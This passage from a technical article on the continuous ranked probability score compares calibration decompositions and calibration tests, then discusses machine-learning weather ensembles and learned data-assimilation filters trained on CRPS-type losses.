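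Other methods recalibrate one threshold or one quantile level at a time. They avoid that breakdown, but can miss errors in how the probabilities fit together. In an example of Arnold and colleagues, the outcome has three possible values, here 9, 10 and 11. The forecaster gives one of them probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, favouring each value equally often:

| Value that the forecaster favours | Stated probabilities of 9, 10, 11 | Actual frequencies |
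|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

When the forecaster gives probability 0.25 to an outcome of at most 9, such an outcome occurs 10 percent of the time on some days and 40 percent on others, which averages 25 percent. The same averaging makes the forecasts look calibrated at every threshold and every quantile, so both methods estimate miscalibration as zero. The true miscalibration is 0.030 out of an average score of 0.417.

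Arnold and colleagues propose a compromise, the isotonic decomposition. It replaces the forecasts with the distributions that give the lowest CRPS on the data, provided that if one day's forecast is lower than another's, meaning its CDF is at least as high at every threshold, the recalibrated forecasts keep that order. They prove that the resulting miscalibration is never negative and lies between the Candille–Talagrand value and the values from single thresholds or quantiles. In the example with three values it is 0.015, half the true miscalibration.

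The comparison of methods used ECMWF's 52-member ensemble forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport in 2015 and 2016, one day ahead. The average CRPS was 0.75 millimetres and the uncertainty was 1.21 millimetres, so the skill was 38 percent. The last two columns of the table follow from these numbers.

| Decomposition | Miscalibration | Resolution | Score left after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
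| Hersbach (modified) | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Threshold by threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Quantile by quantile | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Isotonic | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Candille–Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 | 0 |

Depending on the method, miscalibration makes up 11 to 45 percent of the same score, even excluding the last row. Hersbach's figure may be too low because opposite errors cancel. The isotonic figure is probably too high because the method fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes it scores them on. The two-day wind example is an extreme case. The second day's ensemble is lower than the first at every rank, and so was the wind. The best fit that respects this order is a point mass on each day's wind, so the method counts the whole score of 1.14 as miscalibration. With two years of data the effect is much smaller, but some of it remains.

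The safest estimate comes from recalibrating forecasts with past data and scoring them on new days. Arnold and colleagues report that recalibration methods trained on forecasts from 2007 to 2014 considerably improved the CRPS in 2015 and 2016 at four airports, including Frankfurt. An ECMWF evaluation over European stations found that recalibration gained about two days of lead time for temperature near the ground. The recalibrated forecast for day 6 had about the same CRPS as the raw forecast for day 4. For rainfall the gain was at least one day.

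Practical limits also affect the choice. The isotonic method compares every forecast with every other, and Arnold and colleagues suggest it for fewer than about 100,000 forecasts. It also cannot order two normal distributions with different standard deviations, because their cumulative distribution functions always cross. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut the distributions off outside the range of the outcomes, which made about 90 percent or more of the pairs comparable in their tests. Hersbach's method is much faster and can handle global data sets.

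In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden present their formulas as a way to explain why the CRPS differs between two sets of forecasts. The formulas need only a few averages, but they assume that the errors have the same distribution every day. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation is either 2 or 0.5, an exact forecaster who knows which applies scores 0.705 on average. A single normal distribution with the same overall error variance gives 0.822, so the approximation overstates the minimum by 17 percent.

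### Why calibration does not identify the posterior

Finding no miscalibration does not show that a forecast or an analysis is the Bayesian posterior. The thermometer's forecast distribution was also calibrated, and so is climatology, which Gneiting and Raftery describe as calibrated by construction but often not sharp, meaning that its distributions are wide.

Many calibrated forecasts score between climatology and the exact posterior. Suppose that $a$ on the model day is the sum of two independent signals, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each with variance 1/2. A forecaster receives both but uses only $a_1$, and correctly states a normal distribution with mean $a_1$ and variance 1.5. This forecast is calibrated in the strictest sense, because the outcomes on days with the same stated distribution follow that distribution. Its average score is 0.691, compared with 0.798 for climatology and 0.564 for the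 exact posterior. All three would have zero miscalibration in a decomposition of the score.

Any forecast that is calibrated in this sense is the posterior for some amount of information. Climatology is the posterior for someone who has no data about the day. Calibration can't show whether the forecaster has used all the available data.

Olivier Talagrand and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to validate ensemble variational assimilation. Variational assimilation finds the state that best fits the forecast and the observations together, and the ensemble version repeats the fit many times with different random errors added to the data. In the thermometer example, the method draws a forecast from a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 4, draws a reading from a normal distribution with mean 12 and variance 1, and averages them with weights 0.2 and 0.8. The averages follow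 a normal distribution with mean 11.6 and variance 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8, which is exactly the posterior. The method gives the exact posterior whenever the model is linear and the errors are normal, but not in general.

In the linear case with normal errors, ensemble variational assimilation samples the Bayesian posterior. Jardak and Talagrand (2012), in *Bayesianity of Ensemble Variational Assimilation*, explain that no general test for a Bayesian posterior exists, so for other cases they tested "the much weaker property of reliability". In *Ensemble variational assimilation as a probabilistic estimator* (2018), they applied the method to the 40-variable Lorenz-96 model, and the ensembles were as reliable, and had as much resolution, as in the linear case. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the ensembles sample the chaotic system's posterior, which may have higher resolution.

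An evaluator can look for unused information by testing whether the data help to predict the forecast's errors. If the forecast is the posterior given those data, they don't. The forecaster who ignored $a_2$ fails this check because the error of the forecast mean is $a_2+b$. A weather centre assimilates millions of observations, however, and can test its errors against only a few combinations of them. These checks can therefore show that an analysis is not the posterior, but they can't prove that it is.

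### Tests based on the CRPS

A forecaster's stated distributions imply an average CRPS. Arnold and colleagues show that if the forecasts are calibrated and normal with standard deviations $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, the expected CRPS is the average of $\sigma_i/\sqrt\pi$. An evaluator can compare this with the average CRPS the forecasts achieve.

On the model day, the overconfident forecaster's distributions imply an average score of 0.282, but the observed average is about 0.610. The daily score of a calibrated normal forecast has a standard deviation of $0.403\,\sigma$, which is 0.202 here. After ten independent days the standard error is 0.064, so the expected gap of 0.328 is about five standard errors. This test needs far fewer days than comparing the forecaster with the exact forecast, which took about 32 days to reach two standard errors, and it doesn't require knowing the exact forecast.

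If a forecast is calibrated, the outcome behaves like another draw from the forecast distribution, whatever its shape. The average distance from an ensemble member to the outcome should then equal the average distance between two different members. The difference between these averages would reward overstated uncertainty if used as a score, but it works well as a test because both positive and negative values count as failures.

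The average score can match the average implied by the forecasts because two errors cancel. Suppose a forecaster on the model day is always 0.65 degrees too warm and states a standard deviation of 1.2 degrees. The implied average is 0.677 and the actual average is 0.676, but the lowest possible average is 0.564. Checking the average error separately would reveal the bias.

Errors in the stated standard deviation can also cancel between days. Suppose a forecaster states a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of the days and 1.66 on the others, when the correct value is always 1. The implied scores are 0.28 and 0.94, which average 0.61. The achieved score averages 0.61 on both kinds of day, so the overall averages match. The average scores of calibrated normal forecasts rise in proportion to the stated standard deviation, with a slope of 0.564, but here they don't rise at all. *A Score Regression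 Approach to Assess Calibration of Continuous Probabilistic Predictions* (Held, Rufibach and Balabdaoui, 2010) tests calibration with a regression of this kind.

Observation error can make a good forecast fail, unless the evaluator first adds matching noise to the members.

Passing the test shows that the stated uncertainty is consistent with the outcomes, to the accuracy that the number of days allows. Climatology passes, with implied and achieved scores of 0.798. The forecaster who ignores half of the signal also passes, with both scores at 0.691. The evaluator has to compare their scores over the same days to find out which of them used the data better.

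## Models trained to minimise the score

Developers can train a neural network with the CRPS as its loss, repeatedly adjusting the network's parameters to lower its average score on past or simulated cases. Figures below without a named source are worked examples.

### Learning a distribution from single outcomes

A network for probabilistic forecasts takes the current state and some random numbers, and returns one possible outcome. New random numbers give another member. In each training case, developers often draw just two members, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and compare them with the one outcome $y$ that occurred. With the fair CRPS, the loss is

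$$\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\bigr)$$

When the outcome falls between the two members, the loss is zero and training changes nothing. Otherwise, training moves the nearer member towards the outcome and leaves the other where it is.

These small moves are enough to produce the right distribution. Let $F$ be the network's CDF and $G$ the true one for a given input, and consider a member at $x$. It moves up if the other member is below $x$ and the outcome is above, which has probability $F(x)(1-G(x))$. It moves down if the other member is above $x$ and the outcome is below, which has probability $(1-F(x))\,G(x)$. The difference between these probabilities is $F(x)-G(x)$, so members at $x$ drift upwards if the network puts too much probability below $x$. The drift stops everywhere only when $F=G$, so the network can reach the true conditional distribution without ever being shown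 one.

The atmosphere is never in exactly the same state twice, so in practice training updates average over states that the network can't tell apart. If it can't tell two kinds of situation apart, it learns a mixture of their distributions, which is calibrated but usually wider than the exact posterior.

Other losses teach the network something else. Suppose that, for a given input, the wind is 8 metres per second with probability 0.6 and 12 with probability 0.4:

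| Training loss | What the network learns | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The mean, 9.6 | 3.84 |
| Absolute error | The median, 8 | 1.60 |
| CRPS | 60 percent of members at 8, 40 percent at 12 | 0.96 |

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, which can be a wind speed that never occurs. This is why weather models trained this way blur their forecasts as the lead time grows. Training on the CRPS doesn't fix this for a network that makes a single forecast without random numbers, because the CRPS of a single value is its absolute error, so the network learns the median.

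All three losses level off above zero, even for a perfect network. No network could get the CRPS below 0.96 without more informative inputs, so a CRPS that stops falling there isn't evidence of a fault. But a network that is too small also stops improving, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the network has reached the minimum. Cheon trained two sizes of the same weather network with the same recipe, and the one with 20.8 million parameters had a CRPS 5.2 percent higher than the one with 68.9 million.

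For an uncertain quantity, a training loss close to zero would be a bad sign. Each training case has only one outcome, so a large enough network could memorise it and return ensemble members that all equal it. The network would then be badly overconfident on new cases. Large weather models have a mild form of this overconfidence. Rasp and colleagues explain that a network matches its spread to its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data.

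Their remedy for WeatherNext 3 uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal values. In training, both ensemble members share one selection, so the network can't use differences between selections to create spread. In forecasting, each member gets its own selection, which makes the ensemble wider than it was in training.

### A filter trained on simulated trajectories

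*Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* presents the proper scoring ensemble filter, which learns the analysis step of data assimilation. Its developers simulate a system and record the true states and noisy observations of them. In each cycle, the known model moves each ensemble member forward in time and generates an artificial observation for it. A network then adds a correction to the member. Unlike the proportional correction of an ensemble Kalman filter, this correction can be any function the network can learn of the member, the real and artificial observations, and a summary of the whole ensemble.

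The state has many variables, so the developers use the energy score, which extends the CRPS to vectors:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

The energy score is the pair formula with straight-line distance in place of the absolute difference, and with one variable it is the CRPS. It is strictly proper for the joint distribution of the variables if the mean distance is finite. Its minimum expected value grows with the number of variables. An exact forecast of independent normal variables with standard deviation 1 has an expected score of 0.564 for one variable and 4.44 for forty.

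The central theorem is that the exact analysis distribution minimises the training objective. It assumes an infinitely large ensemble, an average over all possible trajectories, a correct distribution for the starting state, and a network that can reproduce Bayes' theorem exactly for some setting of its parameters. The exact posterior has the lowest expected score in any single cycle (see the thermometer section). The objective is the average of these expected scores over the cycles, so the setting that reproduces Bayes' theorem minimises it. Any other setting with the same average must also reach the minimum in every cycle. Because the score is strictly proper, that setting must therefore give the exact analysis distribution in every cycle, except for observations with probability zero.

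The theorem does not cover situations that the simulated trajectories never reach, or show that training finds the best parameters. A real filter also has few members and a limited number of trajectories. The developers start each ensemble around the true initial state, which the theorem does not cover either, though in tests on one system the filter still worked when they shifted or rescaled the starting ensemble.

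A second theorem shows that the exact filter's average score along a single long trajectory converges to its average over all possible trajectories. The theorem requires the influence of the filter's starting point to fade over time, which the developers assume without proof.

The developers train the network with the standard energy score instead of the fair one. The network corrects each member using the others, so the members are not independent draws. Roberts found that the fair CRPS can reward excessive spread in that situation. The developers themselves argue that the standard version rewards the set of points that best represents the posterior. In their tests, the two versions usually performed about equally well.

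Most experiments used 8,192 trajectories of 60 cycles for training and 64 new ones for testing. The first system has 20 variables, ten of them observed. It is linear with normal errors, so the Kalman filter gives the exact posterior. With ten members, the trained filter was nearly as accurate as ten random draws from the exact posterior and did better than two tuned ensemble Kalman filters. The same network trained on the squared error of the ensemble mean did reasonably well at some training settings and poorly at others.

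The second test is harder for conventional filters. The state is a position $v$ on a circle, and each observation is the cosine of the angle plus noise. Since $v$ and $1-v$ have the same cosine, the posterior usually has two peaks. The filter, trained with 30 members and tested with 10 to 300, reproduced both peaks of a reference distribution computed with a million particles. Four conventional filters with 300 to 3,000 members missed them. The same network also missed them when trained on squared error, which depends only on the members' mean.

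In the three-variable Lorenz-63 model, the developers observed only the first variable, either directly or as its square or arctangent. Their filter was almost always the closest to the reference distribution. A second design keeps the Kalman update and uses a network only to correct it. When trained on the energy score, it was slightly farther from the reference but generally had flatter rank histograms.

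No reference is available for the 40-variable Lorenz-96 model, so the developers scored the ensembles against the simulated truth and noted that even the exact filter would not score zero. They observed ten variables every 0.15 time units. With squared observations, which hide the sign of a variable, the fully learned filter had the lowest energy score. With direct observations, the corrected Kalman filter was better, and it did about equally well whether it was trained on the energy score or on squared error. The benefit of training on the score therefore depends on how far the posterior is from normal. The averages exclude trajectories on which a filter diverged, so they make unstable filters look better than they are.

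In a further test with ten members and longer gaps between observations, no filter had an energy score below 6. An exact forecast of 40 independent normal variables scores 6 if each has a standard deviation of about 1.35. That much uncertainty is plausible for a chaotic system with three quarters of its variables unobserved, so a score of 6 doesn't by itself mean that a filter has failed.

### Weather ensembles

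ECMWF trains its weather model AIFS-CRPS on decades of past analyses, using the almost fair CRPS as the loss. The model creates ensemble members by injecting random fields into its network. The current operational version, AIFS ENS v2, has run since May 2026. Its loss splits each weather field into components, from broad patterns to fine detail, and scores each one separately.

Google DeepMind's Functional Generative Network (FGN), the basis of WeatherNext 2, injects one short random vector for the whole globe. WeatherNext 3 uses the same approach with a larger network and adds hourly satellite images as input. It is trained to minimise the fair CRPS, computed from two ensemble members and averaged over locations, with a separate weight for each variable.

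Sonny-ENS gets all its randomness from dropout. Cheon first trained the network on a deterministic loss, then on the fair CRPS of two-member ensembles for a single 12-hour step, and finally on forecasts of up to 72 hours made by feeding the network its own output. Without the last stage, the CRPS was 2.8 percent higher. Training took 2.7 days on one graphics processor, compared with a reported 490 processor-days for FGN and 896 for AIFS-CRPS, which were trained on different hardware.

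The table gives the main improvements in CRPS. ENS is ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

| Model | Baseline | Lower CRPS by | Variables and lead times | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonny-ENS | ENS | 8.3% | Seven variables, days 1 to 10, 2022 | ERA5 |
| FGN | Sonny-ENS | 6.3% | The same | ERA5 |
| WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 | about 5% | Upper-air variables, medium range, 2024 | ECMWF's operational analysis |
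| WeatherNext 3 | AIFS ENS v2 | about 10% | Upper-air variables, first week, July and August 2026 | Each model's own analysis |
| WeatherNext 3 | ENS | up to 40% | Temperature at 2 metres, short lead times, 2024 | Stations left out of training |

Sonny-ENS improved on ENS most for temperature at 2 metres, by 16.8 percent, and least for wind at 10 metres, by 4.2 percent. Rasp and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext 3's 5 percent gain over WeatherNext 2 is equivalent to about six hours of lead time. WeatherNext 3 scored worse than WeatherNext 2 on some variables at 6 and occasionally 12 hours ahead. The comparison with AIFS ENS v2 covers only six weeks, during which that model was roughly level with WeatherNext 2 for temperature at weather stations and slightly worse for wind.

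Different starting data explain part of the gain in some of these comparisons. Sonny-ENS starts from ERA5 and is scored against ERA5, while ENS starts from the operational analysis. When Cheon started Sonny-ENS from the operational analysis, its CRPS rose by 8.8 to 13.9 percent on day 1 but by less than 1.5 percent after day 10. Because ERA5 uses 12-hour windows, its state for midnight includes observations up to 9 in the morning, which no forecaster has at midnight.

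GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that turns random noise into a forecast in many small steps, shows how much the starting data can affect the CRPS. In 2020 Sonny-ENS had a CRPS 5.2 percent lower than the version of GenCast started from the operational analysis, but the version started from ERA5 had a CRPS 2.8 percent lower than Sonny-ENS. The two versions of GenCast differ by about 8 percent, as much as the headline gain of Sonny-ENS over ENS.

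Losses other than the CRPS can also give good ensembles. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) trained nearly the same large network in three ways: on the CRPS, as a diffusion model like GenCast, and as a related type of generative model called a stochastic interpolant. All three beat ENS against ERA5 for most variables in 2020. The interpolant compared best with GenCast, scoring lower than it for about the first week. The CRPS version was worse than GenCast for the first two days and better around days 8 to 10. It makes each forecast in one pass, so a six-hour step took 3.3 seconds, against 88 and 94 seconds for the other two.

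The spread of these ensembles varies realistically with the weather, although each training case has only one outcome. In Sonny-ENS, dropout injects most of its randomness in the tropics, but over three days the spread grows fastest along the mid-latitude storm tracks. Cheon found a spatial correlation of 0.91 between this growth and the Eady growth rate, a standard measure of how quickly the atmosphere amplifies small disturbances. The loss has no term for this pattern, so the network must have learned it from the data.

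### What a pointwise score leaves free

Most of these models compute the CRPS separately at each location and average the results. This constrains the distribution at each location but not how values at different locations vary together. Kossaifi and colleagues point out that the CRPS is strictly proper for a single quantity, but that this average is not strictly proper for a forecast of a whole field.

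Suppose that two towns are always either both one degree warmer than normal or both one degree colder, with equal probability. Three forecasts give each town the correct distribution:

| Forecast | CRPS at each town | CRPS of the two-town average | Energy score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warm or both cold (the truth) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Each town warm or cold independently | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
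| Always one warm and one cold | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

The pointwise CRPS scores each place separately, so training on it can't distinguish between forecasts that give two towns the same individual temperature distributions but differ in how the two temperatures vary together. This doesn't matter to someone who needs the temperature at only one town. But an electricity company that serves both would have no warning of a day when both are cold if the forecast always paired a cold town with a warm one. The same problem arises for rain over a river basin, where the flood risk depends on the total.

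WeatherNext 3 shows traces of this freedom. Rasp and colleagues write that training on each location separately lets the model "cheat" on how locations vary together. Individual members contain faint hexagonal patterns that follow the network's internal mesh, most visibly in rainfall and station forecasts. A member's station forecasts can also be too warm or too cold across the whole globe, and this error changes abruptly every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. Quantiles of the whole ensemble are largely free of these flaws, except in Antarctica. The developers reduced the global errors in rainfall and cloud cover by adding the CRPS of the global average to the loss. A term of this kind separates the three forecasts in the table.

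The energy score also separates them, so it is a possible replacement. Lang and colleagues tested it in July 2026 by training three versions of AIFS-CRPS at a resolution of about one degree. One used the almost fair CRPS at each point, another the energy score of the whole global field, and the third the energy scores of small neighbourhoods with a weak global term. The global term is necessary because a neighbourhood score cannot detect errors in long-range patterns.

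In forecasts for 2022, the three versions had almost the same CRPS outside the tropics. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did best, and the global energy score version did somewhat worse than the other two.

They then trained twelve smaller models to examine how much variation the forecasts contained at each length scale. The pointwise CRPS and the global energy score constrained the small scales poorly. Every loss that treated scales separately gave more realistic fields, and the weight on each scale mattered more than the choice of score. Lang and colleagues call the study preliminary and warn that larger models or higher resolution might change the results.

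The weak performance of the global energy score is consistent with its strict propriety, because the penalty for missing fine detail can be positive but tiny. Suppose a field consists of one random value with standard deviation 1, shared by every point on a very large grid, plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 at each point. A smooth forecast omits the noise and widens the shared value slightly, so every point has the correct distribution and the pointwise CRPS is minimal. If distance is the root-mean-square difference over the grid, as in Lang and colleagues' work, the forecast's energy score is only 0.2 percent above the minimum. But its CRPS for the difference between two neighbouring points is 41 percent above the minimum, because the forecast difference is always zero. Including such differences in the training loss therefore gives a network a much stronger incentive to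 produce the fine detail.

### Coherent fields from shared noise

Supporters of pointwise training reply that the network's design can supply what the loss leaves out. FGN uses the same short random vector at every location, so a member can't vary independently from one place to another. If both towns share one random number, the second forecast in the table is impossible. The third is still possible, because the network could turn the same number into warmth in one town and cold in the other. In a real network the same layers process every part of the globe, which probably makes opposite responses in neighbouring places hard to learn, but the loss does not rule them out.

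The evidence for this reply comes from forecasts. Rasp and colleagues report that FGN's forecasts have largely realistic joint structure and are reliable for tropical cyclones, which depend on wind and pressure over a wide area. They also averaged WeatherNext 3's rainfall forecasts over regions of increasing size and found no systematic loss of skill relative to ENS.

Sonny-ENS draws its dropout separately for each member and has no joint term in its loss. Cheon found that its members' small-scale variation in temperature and humidity stayed within 2.5 percent of ERA5 up to day 10. Their pressure-level height and surface wind had 31 percent too much variation at the smallest scales.

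Kossaifi and colleagues instead gave the network a random vector of 3,328 numbers and added a second CRPS to the loss, computed on the strength of the field's variation at each length scale. They report that this term stabilised training without any limit on the amount of noise. The term does not measure where the highs and lows are, so a forecast could have the right amount of fine detail in the wrong places, though the pointwise CRPS constrains the positions to some extent.

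### How much predictability remains

The weather models' scores, like those of the filters, put an upper limit on the unknown minimum. In the 2022 comparison, with the CRPS of ENS scaled to 100, Sonny-ENS scores about 92 and FGN about 86. The minimum for those seven variables, scored against ERA5, is therefore probably no higher than 86. These comparisons don't show how far below 86 it is, so it could be 85 or 50.

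Sonny-ENS is almost perfectly calibrated by one measure, with a ratio of spread to error of 0.99, and yet FGN has the lower CRPS.

A model's score can also improve because new information lowers the minimum achievable score. WeatherNext 3 uses satellite images at least five hours newer than the latest available analysis, and some of its largest gains over WeatherNext 2 are in humidity at middle and upper levels, which the satellites observe. Part of its improvement therefore probably comes from the newer data, which would also have improved an exact forecaster's score. The gap between the model's score and the minimum may have changed very little.
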